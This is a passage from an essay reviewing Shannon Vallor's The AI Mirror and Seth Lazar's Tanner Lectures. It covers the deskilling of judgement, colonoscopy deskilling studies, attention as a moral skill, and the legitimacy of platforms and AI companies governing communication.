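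Better AI would need engineers, officials and users with good judgement, but present AI gives them less chance to develop it. Vallor calls this the bootstrapping problem. Aristotle faced a similar puzzle, since people become just by acting justly, which seems to require being just already. He replied that beginners can do just things under someone else's guidance. Vallor can give a similar answer, because judgement comes in degrees and people who have some can use it to gain more. They can therefore solve the problem unless judgement declines faster than they can rebuild it.

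The premise about practice needs qualifying, because practice doesn't always teach. A judge can pass sentences for twenty years and only become quicker at applying the same prejudice. The bias that Vallor finds in the data also came from people exercising their own judgement, so she can't assume that human decisions are better. Her best answer is that people can argue each other out of their prejudices. In *Shannon Vallor, The AI Mirror*, Furlanis (2024), who finds much of the book's argument perfunctory, reports Vallor's view that societies won their moral victories through long and difficult public engagement. The loss from handing decisions to AI is therefore greatest where people could previously challenge them.

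### How much of the book is about democracy

Vallor connects judgement with self-government. She writes, "When we can no longer know ourselves, we can no longer govern ourselves" (p. 139), and then writes of surrendering a collective capacity for self-determination. She discusses Multivac, the computer in Isaac Asimov's stories whose predictions make democratic decisions pointless. She also warns that opaque systems give the powerful a "virtually bulletproof accountability shield", because an official can blame the software.

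But Vallor offers no theory of democracy. She doesn't work out which decisions citizens should make together or how many citizens must judge well. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, she says she hasn't written a book about how to govern AI. Graeff goes further than Vallor, describing society as on a slippery slope towards losing its capacity for self-government.

That step depends on the further premise that people who stop making moral decisions at work or at home also become worse citizens. This is plausible for jurors and councillors, whose public role is largely to hear reasons and judge cases. It is less clear for voters, who decide rarely and in very large numbers. A democracy can also survive much poor judgement if its courts, parties and newspapers correct mistakes, although those institutions also need people with good judgement to run them.

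### A mirror that solves open problems

On 2 December 2026 the AI company Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, December 2026). Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. Roughly, the question is whether every well-behaved transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space keeps some smaller part of that space within itself. The paper gives a counterexample, so the answer is no. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

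Some of Vallor's remarks now seem dated, such as her statement in the book that AI systems "can't think their way out of a paper bag". But progress in AI doesn't refute her central claim about thinking, because that claim is about experience. "Thinking without experience is like water without the hydrogen," she told Nautilus. A proof shows what a system can produce, but not that producing it feels like anything. In an essay, *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she points out that the Colossus computer already beat people at codebreaking in the Second World War, and she denies that any number of such tasks adds up to a human mind. This defence works, but if thinking requires experience by definition, we learn very little about what AI can do from the claim that it doesn't think.

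The claim about the past is harder to defend. Vallor accepts that AI can produce new things, but thinks they mostly follow the broad patterns of its training data. The counterexample answered a question that had been open for decades, so the model can't simply have copied it from that data. She could narrow her claim to AI that makes predictions about people. A parole system that compares prisoners with earlier prisoners still projects the past forward. The mathematical case also differs from questions of value, because mathematicians agreed in advance on what would count as a solution and software could check it, whereas no software can check whether a country should care less about economic growth.

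Hudson doubts that AI is excluded from the space of reasons. Sellars required a speaker to be able to justify what they say, and Hudson thinks language models can do this. He also cites ELIZA, a 1966 program that made its users feel heard and understood, but it is a poor example because it mostly turned people's sentences back into questions and couldn't justify anything. Current models are a much better example, since they can defend an argument step by step. Vallor's best reply is that giving reasons also commits the person who gives them. When a judge explains a defendant's sentence, the next defendant can demand the same treatment, and the judge has to answer. This point concerns responsibility and doesn't show that AI can't reason.

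The deskilling argument doesn't depend on AI being mindless. People lose practice whenever something else makes their decisions. They will probably defer more readily to a system that is usually right, which is why Multivac's good predictions make it a threat to democracy.

How bad it would be to lose our skill at making moral decisions depends partly on how reliable AI is. Few people mind being slow at long division, because calculators are reliable. If AI made moral decisions just as reliably, losing that skill might be equally tolerable. Vallor could insist that AI will never do so, but then her case depends on how future systems turn out. Her case is stronger if it relies on Ortega's view that deciding what to become is part of living a human life. If he is right, nobody can delegate that decision, much as nobody can hire someone else to have their friendships. This argument will not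 persuade someone who cares only about good outcomes, and no experiment could settle the disagreement.

### Endoscopists without their software

The best-known evidence for deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 endoscopists whose clinics had introduced software that highlights suspicious growths. Across 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent before the software arrived to 22.4 per cent afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop.

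The software may not be the cause. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes in Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so a heavier workload could explain the drop. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, classes the result as a "signal", meaning it suggests a hypothesis but doesn't establish it.

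A later Norwegian trial found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Among the less experienced doctors, this rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent after they stopped using it. Among the experienced doctors, it fell from 28.3 to 26.7 per cent, then rose to 27.2 per cent. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before, although some of the less experienced doctors did so few procedures in the last phase that the trial could have missed a modest change.

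Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after taking AI away, whereas Budzyń's team tested doctors who were still using it on other patients. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary, but that is little reassurance if nobody intends to take the AI away.

Both studies measured a professional skill, spotting growths on a screen, rather than moral or civic judgement. They make Vallor's mechanism somewhat more credible but don't show that it applies to fairness or courage. Moral judgement might hold up better, because someone who lets software sort job applications still has to use it with children and neighbours. Hendricks notes that the effect depends on how widespread the reliance is and what other opportunities for practice remain. But a decline in moral judgement would be harder to notice, because no laboratory test can show that someone missed an injustice.

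### Attention as a moral skill

Work on recommender systems bears more directly on civic life. Schuster and Lazar (2024), in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, argue that paying attention well is a moral skill. People can go wrong in what they attend to, how much, in what way and for what reasons. A swimmer who sees a child struggling in the water but keeps thinking about lap times gives the child too little attention. A babysitter who stares at a phone all evening is negligent even if the child sleeps the whole time.

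They think citizens have similar duties to one another. In their example, Americans owed it to each other to follow the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and those who scrolled past with indifference or followed it closely but with glee failed in that duty.

People learn moral attention from feedback, as when a child stares at someone in a wheelchair and an adult says not to. A recommender system instead directs users to whatever they are likely to engage with, which Schuster and Lazar argue can undermine moral attention. They add that outsourcing attention might be a problem even if the system directed it well, because users would still miss out on the practice. Their argument is a smaller-scale version of Vallor's and applies to something citizens do every day.

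They also accept that moral skills can depend heavily on context. That weakens the idea of a general decline, since someone who follows the news badly may still be an attentive friend. But it also means being a good friend won't make up for lost practice in following public affairs.

### An AI that asks questions

AI might also give people more practice. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, shares Vallor's fear of a life run by recommendations, which he calls "autocomplete for life". He also thinks people who refuse AI's help will be overwhelmed by the number of decisions they face. He therefore proposes AI that asks questions, as Socrates did, and leaves users to reach their own conclusions.

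Koralus says that a view can be someone's own even when another person's question led them to it. For example, someone may believe that knowledge is justified true belief until a tutor asks about a person who looks at a stopped watch that happens to show the right time. Most people conclude that this person doesn't know the time, so they give up the definition, and Koralus counts the new view as their own. His test is whether a judgement would survive a suitable range of further questions, a condition he calls erotetic equilibrium. A food-delivery app that advertises the most popular dish works against this equilibrium, because a hurried customer may order the dish out of a fear of missing out that wouldn't survive reflection.

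This only partly answers Vallor's claim that AI removes occasions for judgement. Practical wisdom includes noticing which questions a situation raises, and here the AI would supply those questions. A manager whose assistant always prompts them to consider how a new rota will affect the night staff gets good at answering that question but may never learn to raise it unprompted. Human tutors deal with this by gradually giving fewer prompts, but a company that sells an assistant has little reason to make it unnecessary.

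Whoever picks the questions can also steer the answers. Koralus wants users to control their own systems and to draw on sets of questions that different communities develop. He also requires the AI itself to seek truth, which Vallor, who sees AI as a mirror, thinks it can't do. But an AI may not need experience to ask a useful question.

A good AI adviser doesn't automatically improve its users' reasoning. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. It is unknown whether a system designed on Koralus's plan would do better.

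### Learning from a reflection

Story (2024), in *Review of The AI Mirror*, thinks Vallor neglects what AI could add to self-knowledge. Story argues that memoirs, rituals and historical fiction also reflect people back to themselves, and that nobody can choose freely without understanding how the past affects them. Vallor would accept much of this. She writes that AI has made the scale of racism and sexism impossible to deny, and contrasts Narcissus with Prudentia, the Roman figure of practical wisdom, who holds a mirror to learn from the past.

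One objection, raised in Comment, is that Vallor doesn't explain how to tell the two ways of looking in the mirror apart. One way is to ask what people do with the reflection. Amazon scrapped a recruitment tool in 2018 because it ranked women lower. A company learns from the mirror if it treats such a ranking as evidence about its own past hiring, but repeats the pattern if it uses the ranking to choose staff.

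Story also expects people to get over their confusions about AI. Arthur Conan Doyle believed in the Cottingley photographs of fairies, but people have since learned what photographs can and can't prove. Vallor's best reply is that predictions about people can be self-fulfilling. If software predicts that a student won't become a physicist and steers her away from physics, she won't become one, and the record will seem to confirm the prediction. A faked photograph can't make what it shows real in this way. People can also lose skills without being confused about AI. Drivers know that a satnav isn't a person, but they may still get lost without it.

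### Who is supposed to become wise

Several reviewers think the book offers too few remedies. Lee would have liked concrete proposals for institutions and design. Smith and Bakiner (2025), in a review also titled *The AI Mirror*, ask what people must do together to achieve "technomoral wisdom", Vallor's term for the practical wisdom that a technological society needs. But they also caution against expecting too much of one book.

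Vallor suggests that organisations ask how a tool could preserve or enlarge the room for human reasoning. She likes the idea of AI that matches suicidal callers with volunteer counsellors, because it leaves the counselling to people. She also wants to change the economic incentives behind AI, and cites cars and aviation as dangerous technologies that governments have regulated without ending innovation.

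The lack of detail is still a bigger problem for Vallor than for most authors. If people's judgement is weakening, urging them to be wiser is unlikely to be enough, but institutions can require them to practise it. A hospital could have its endoscopists do some procedures without AI, and a court could make judges write down their reasons before they see a risk score. Vallor could adopt rules like these without changing her argument.

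Smith and Bakiner also expect some readers to wonder whether the mirror comparison can support as much of Vallor's argument as she intends. Her argument from practice doesn't depend on it, and would hold just as well if AI were more like an oracle or a servant. Hudson complains that she portrays the leaders of Silicon Valley as villains, but the argument doesn't depend on their motives either, since a well-meaning hospital could also deskill its doctors. Motives matter more for remedies, because companies that profit from dependence will resist rules against it. Vallor blames weak regulation on a loss of political will, but citizens would need some of the judgement she thinks they are losing to recover that will.

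## The power to govern communication, Lazar's Tanner Lectures

Seth Lazar, a political philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, thinks citizens can be wronged by having no say in which posts reach them, or in whether anyone sees their own, even if this doesn't impair their judgement. He argued this in two lectures at Stanford, which MINT Lab's *Tanner Lectures* dates to 26 and 27 January 2023. In the first, he asks what could give anyone the right to govern people through software. In the second, he applies his answer to public debate online.

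Lazar has published both texts, but *The Algorithmic City*, the book that combines them, has not yet appeared. It was due in 2026, and Bibliotekenes, a Norwegian library supplier, now expects it on 11 February 2027. According to MINT Lab's *The Algorithmic City*, the book will include commentaries by four other scholars and a reply from Lazar.

### Power from inside a relationship

Algorithmic intermediaries are computational systems, such as feeds and search engines, that connect people and actively shape how they deal with each other. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, also includes Amazon, Uber, chatbots, email filters and the software that monitors warehouse workers. Parole software of the kind Vallor worries about doesn't count, because it advises a judge without connecting two people. Lazar uses "Algorithmic City" for the whole network of relationships that run through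 such systems. It overlaps with the physical world, so a driver who gets every fare through an app is part of it while sitting in traffic.

Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options, beliefs or desires. Laws and physical spaces mostly do this from outside a relationship, by setting limits within which people deal with each other directly. He calls this extrinsic power. Adapting an image from the philosopher John Dewey, he compares it to the banks that direct a river, and intermediary power to the bonds between the water's molecules. Two neighbours quarrelling in the street can say whatever they like, though one may sue the other afterwards. On a platform, they can do only what the software allows, so they can't reply to each other if it has no reply button.

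Go-betweens have always had some of this power. Iago watches Othello and adapts his lies to what he sees, but he can work on only a few people at a time. Lazar calls such power agential, because someone directs it and can adjust it to each person. A language also shapes what people can say to each other, and Lazar calls its power structural, because it affects millions of people but nobody can change it at will. Algorithmic intermediaries can reach as many people as a language does and still be adjusted to each person. Mark Zuckerberg didn't need users to cooperate when he decided to alter Facebook's News Feed to reduce the spread of polarising political posts.

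This makes it easier to hold someone responsible. Critics of capitalism or of sexist language have struggled to say who should change such structures, because they grow out of many uncoordinated choices. But a feed has an owner who can change it within days. Lazar accepts that the owner may not foresee the results, so responsibility for the design is clearer than responsibility for all its effects.

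Lazar says this power runs in three directions. Companies have power over users. A search engine can ruin a shop by demoting it, and Meta's virtual world, Horizon, can keep avatars apart so that users can't grope each other's. Platforms also give users power over one another, as when a thousand strangers abuse one woman. Over time, companies also reshape social structures such as dating, news and the music business by changing how people deal with each other. Lazar thinks that many, perhaps most, of the harms of digital life come from other users, which matters when he asks whether societies should get rid of the power to govern communication.

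### Three tests for those who govern

Lazar is suspicious of any new power because he cares about three values. Negative liberty is protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it. Relational equality means that people recognise each other as moral equals and live under institutions that support this. Collective self-determination is a community's joint power to shape the terms on which its members live together. If one person has power over three others, those three are at risk of interference and rank below that person, and the group isn't deciding together how to live.

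Lazar doesn't conclude that algorithmic power should be abolished, because people gain too much from intermediaries to give them up. Someone also has to stop users from abusing one another, and often only the intermediary can. He adds that companies have so far reshaped society as a side effect of seeking profit, and that intermediaries designed with the three values in mind could help societies escape unjust habits.

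The people who hold the power must therefore pass three tests. The "what" test is whether they use it for justified ends. The "how" test is whether they follow proper procedures, such as publishing rules, applying them consistently and hearing appeals. The "who" test is whether they have a right to the power, which for Lazar must come from the people they govern, through democratic procedures. Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, often reaches reasonable conclusions with great procedural care, but it fails the "who" test because Facebook created it unilaterally.

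AI companies face the same tests when they "align" a chatbot with human values. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, one copy of a model writes pairs of answers to many prompts, and another copy ranks them against written principles. Further training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Engineers usually describe this as controlling the model, but Lazar points out that it also controls the user, who can no longer get bomb-making instructions, for example. He accepts that companies are right to prevent such harm, but good refusals answer at best the "what" question.

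On the "how" question, Lazar notes that Anthropic's first list of principles drew on both the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, and did not rank them. The model had to resolve conflicts between the principles, and nobody could hold it to account for how it did so. He concludes that the model governs users along with the company. Anthropic has since replaced the list with a longer document that ranks its priorities. This improves the procedure, but the company still decides alone.

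A company can claim democratic backing when its chatbot refuses to help with something legislatures have banned, such as bomb-making, but not when the chatbot declines to write a lawful satire of a religion or when the company decides what counts as a balanced answer about abortion.

### A city where nobody can disobey

Lazar imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual world where most residents spend most of their time, to find out what the right to govern consists in. Its designers have made their rules impossible to break. If a resident tries to hit someone, nothing happens. Nobody can steal virtual property, and software blocks forbidden messages before anyone receives them.

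Most modern theories of authority barely apply to such a place. John Rawls asked when a state may coerce its citizens, and Joseph Raz asked when people have reason to obey the law. In Pre-Emptopolis nobody makes threats, and a duty to obey has no point where residents cannot disobey. But residents could still ask what entitles a company to decide what they may say to each other, so authority cannot be only about coercion and obedience. Lazar concludes that authority is the right to govern, meaning the right to settle, implement and enforce a community's basic norms by whatever means. People have a matching duty not to resist that power, though they may still resist particular decisions.

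A defender of the older theories could say that Pre-Emptopolis coerces people without threatening them, much as a locked door confines them. But that would stretch "coercion" to cover what Lazar calls pre-emption, and the designers would still have to justify themselves.

The example also shows what people could lose if software replaced law. Law works only if most people know what it says and choose to comply, so it has to be public, and people can break it openly. Lazar calls these features "accidental virtues" because they are by-products of how law works. Rosa Parks could refuse to give up her seat on a segregated bus in 1955 because nothing physically prevented her from staying in it. A filter that blocks messages works just as well if nobody knows about it, and people can't rally around a message they never receive. Lazar doesn't expect anyone to build a perfect Pre-Emptopolis, since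 people find ways around software, but a few people's skill at evading it wouldn't give everyone else a way to protest.

### What freedom of expression leaves out

The second lecture is about platforms such as TikTok and YouTube. They shape communication by deciding, for example, whether users can be anonymous or reply to strangers, and they distribute attention by choosing what to recommend. A government can use freedom of expression, understood as a right against interference, to decide when to leave speakers alone, but platforms don't have that option because every design helps some kinds of communication and hinders others. Lazar compares platforms to an authority that decides what language a community will speak and can revise it overnight, a task for which a rule against interfering with speech would offer little guidance.

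Lazar still thinks freedom of expression is a basic right, and he grounds it in autonomy. Only I can control my thoughts and values, and they are central to who I am, so I have a strong claim to authority over them and their expression. But communicating also requires someone to listen, and online it requires a company to carry the message, so a right to be left alone can't determine how a platform should distribute other people's attention.

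On the broad definition Lazar uses, manipulation harms autonomy, but autonomy isn't one of his three basic values. In a footnote to the first lecture, he says that positive liberty, the ability to make authentic choices between desirable options, may eventually prove central to judging the Algorithmic City. He relies on negative liberty instead so that more readers can accept his argument. As a result, evidence that AI barely changes anyone's beliefs would not refute him. But his three tests are little help in judging the case of someone who uses a fairly run, democratically authorised platform and still never thinks for themselves.

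Lazar's positive ideal is communicative justice, under which platforms should promote people's interests in communicating while treating them as moral equals. Some of these interests matter for their own sake, such as being heard, having a real conversation and being addressed as an equal. Others serve further ends, such as knowledge, cooperation, a sense of identity and entertainment. The most important collective interest is what he calls civic robustness, the extent to which public debate helps people subject to a governing power form a public that can hold that power to account.

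Civic robustness is different from democracy. Lazar says his university at the time was not democratic, and perhaps shouldn't have been, but that its students and staff still needed to be able to criticise those who ran it. The ideal also demands less of citizens than Coeckelbergh's thick democracy. They must tolerate and trust one another enough to act together, but they needn't argue in terms of the common good. Lazar suspects that rules of good argument mostly favour people who are already privileged.

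Lazar rejects two popular ways of ordering a feed. One maximises engagement, on the theory that people know what they want. But the platform has helped form those wants, and inflammatory posts tend to attract the most attention. The other shows the newest posts first. He sees merit in this because nobody has to judge whose post deserves to be seen. But it leaves users to do the sorting and gives up the chance to draw many people's attention to the same problem. Tenants of one bad landlord in five cities might never see each other's complaints in a chronological feed, whereas a feed designed for civic robustness could bring them together.

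The same technique could assemble a mob, so the outcome depends on how well a platform can promote trust and toleration. Lazar says that platforms should experiment and find ways to measure progress toward such goals, but he admits that this will be hard. He also wants platforms to share attention fairly, by giving speakers a fair opportunity to find an audience and making sure that disadvantaged groups aren't worse served as listeners.

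Lazar also considers harms that no single user causes. In his example, a thousand people each press a button that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of drowning a man in a tank. If the chances are independent, the man has about a 63 per cent chance of drowning, although almost every press does nothing. Lazar thinks online radicalisation can work like this. Banning someone for one post that contributes to it would be disproportionate, so he would have platforms show such posts to fewer people. But doing this quietly would be the invisible kind of government that makes Pre-Emptopolis troubling, so he suggests telling authors what the platform did and why, though he accepts that this may provoke some of them.

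### Law can remove options too

Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, agrees that platforms govern people, but thinks Lazar exaggerates how much platforms differ from the law. The law, too, can make an act impossible without prohibiting it. Under the old doctrine of coverture, a married woman couldn't keep property in her own name because the law treated her as an extension of her husband's legal person. The law can also change quickly. Jørgensen cites Padua in Italy, where the authorities retroactively removed some mothers in same-sex couples from their children's birth certificates.

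Jørgensen instead distinguishes between kinds of option. Some options, such as marrying or standing for office, exist only because social rules create them, and whoever controls the rules can abolish them, in law or in software. Other options, such as speaking, have so many uses that nobody can block only the unwanted ones. In 2022, protesters in China held up blank sheets of paper, and their supporters got past online filters by repeatedly posting the characters for "good" and "yes". Publicity and room for resistance are therefore virtues of rules that need people's compliance, but many laws take effect without it.

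The two also disagree about neutrality. Lazar argues that a legislature can permit an activity without endorsing it by staying silent, whereas a platform has to build whatever it permits and is therefore implicated in it. Jørgensen replies that a platform that lets people post text doesn't endorse every sentence they write. Governments can't always avoid taking sides either. For example, a city that installs a park bench has to decide whether its armrests will stop a homeless person from lying down.

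Jørgensen is right on both points, so Lazar's contrast between law and software is a difference of degree. Lazar's three tests still hold, and they apply more widely, since legislatures that remove options also need to justify doing so. The power of platforms is still partly new, because a platform can apply a different rule to each user and change it every hour, whereas Padua changed the position of a whole class of parents.

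Jørgensen would also start from the rights of the governed rather than those of the ruler. She borrows from the philosopher Quill Kukla to propose a "right to the algorithmic city", which includes real influence on the rules people live under online. This right would cover wrongs that nobody in particular commits, such as a pattern of harassment that drives women out of a forum. Under it, an election mandate would not be enough if users had no way to change how a platform treated them.

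### Whether people can avoid the power or authorise it

Lazar's case against abolishing algorithmic power assumes that people won't give up intermediaries. After India banned TikTok in 2020, many TikTok users there moved to Instagram and YouTube, which suggests that he is right about intermediaries in general. But the ban also shows that a country can do without a particular one. Some intermediaries also have much less power than others, such as the messaging app Signal, which carries encrypted conversations without ranking them. A society could therefore reduce this power before deciding who should hold it, for instance by making platforms exchange messages with their rivals.

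Lazar doubts that competition would be enough. He argues that effective government needs some central authority, and that people can't each choose a healthy public debate the way they choose a phone. He also doesn't think that the freedom to leave gives a platform the right to govern those who stay. If the only two platforms available are badly run, choosing one doesn't authorise it to govern. These are good reasons for not relying on the market, but they don't show that platforms must be as large as they are now.

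His other difficult assumption is that democratic authorisation is possible. A platform can have billions of users in nearly every country, and no electorate includes them all. When the European Union regulates a platform and the company applies the rules worldwide, people in Kenya live under decisions made by politicians they can't vote out. Lazar himself says that the transnational character of the Algorithmic City is a deep problem for democratic authority.

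Votes among users haven't worked well. In 2012 Facebook asked its users whether to stop holding votes on its policies. Fewer than 700,000 of roughly a billion took part, far below the 30 per cent needed for a binding result, and the company ended the votes. Lazar warns of this kind of "participation theater", in which people don't want to spend time governing a platform and the company controls the agenda.

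Lazar would prefer elected governments to set a broad mandate and independent bodies or private companies to carry it out. Public broadcasters such as the BBC are one model. He wants governments to stay out of daily decisions because he regards states as both the main protectors of free communication and the greatest threat to it. This could work for political advertising, which usually addresses one electorate. It is less clear whose mandate should govern a conversation between someone in Nairobi and someone in Warsaw.

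Lazar would let companies that aim at communicative justice govern until better institutions exist, because they are competent and there is no alternative. If better institutions never emerge, this provisional authority could become permanent, and it would belong to the kind of company whose unilateral rule he objects to.

### Chatbots in public debate and personal agents

According to MINT Lab's summary, Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali also think democracies should keep language models out of formal decisions but use them to strengthen the informal public sphere, where citizens look for information, form publics and hold leaders to account. The tests from the first lecture support keeping models out of formal decisions, since these bind everyone and nobody can hold a model responsible for them.

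The boundary is less clear in practice. The British government has considered using language models to summarise responses to public consultations. A summary has no formal force, but a minister who reads nothing else won't see the objections it omits. On the informal side, if people discover through a chatbot that others share their complaint, whoever controls the chatbot can influence whether a public forms.

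In the first lecture, Lazar said that agents built on language models might become "universal intermediaries", which would operate all digital technology on a user's behalf. He added that security problems or the awkwardness of typing instructions might prevent this. In 2026, OpenAI and Meta released personal agents, a step towards what he described.

In the second lecture, Lazar hoped for agents that would ask people what they wanted to see, search the internet for it and perhaps run on users' own phones. Such agents could weaken the platforms' hold on attention, but he feared the platforms would build them first. An agent from Meta would probably do little to help, since Meta also owns Facebook and Instagram. A company without a feed of its own has less reason to keep people scrolling, but it would still limit what its agent may do. Lazar's Johns Hopkins University profile lists a 2025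 paper of his that calls instead for "agent advocates", which users would control.

The "who" question also becomes harder when one person's agent deals with someone else. When a tenant's agent writes to a landlord, only the tenant has chosen the agent. If the landlord uses one too, two companies' systems may conduct most of the negotiation under rules that neither person helped to make. Giving up an agent would also be harder than closing a social media account, because the agent might by then be handling the tenant's email, shopping and bills.
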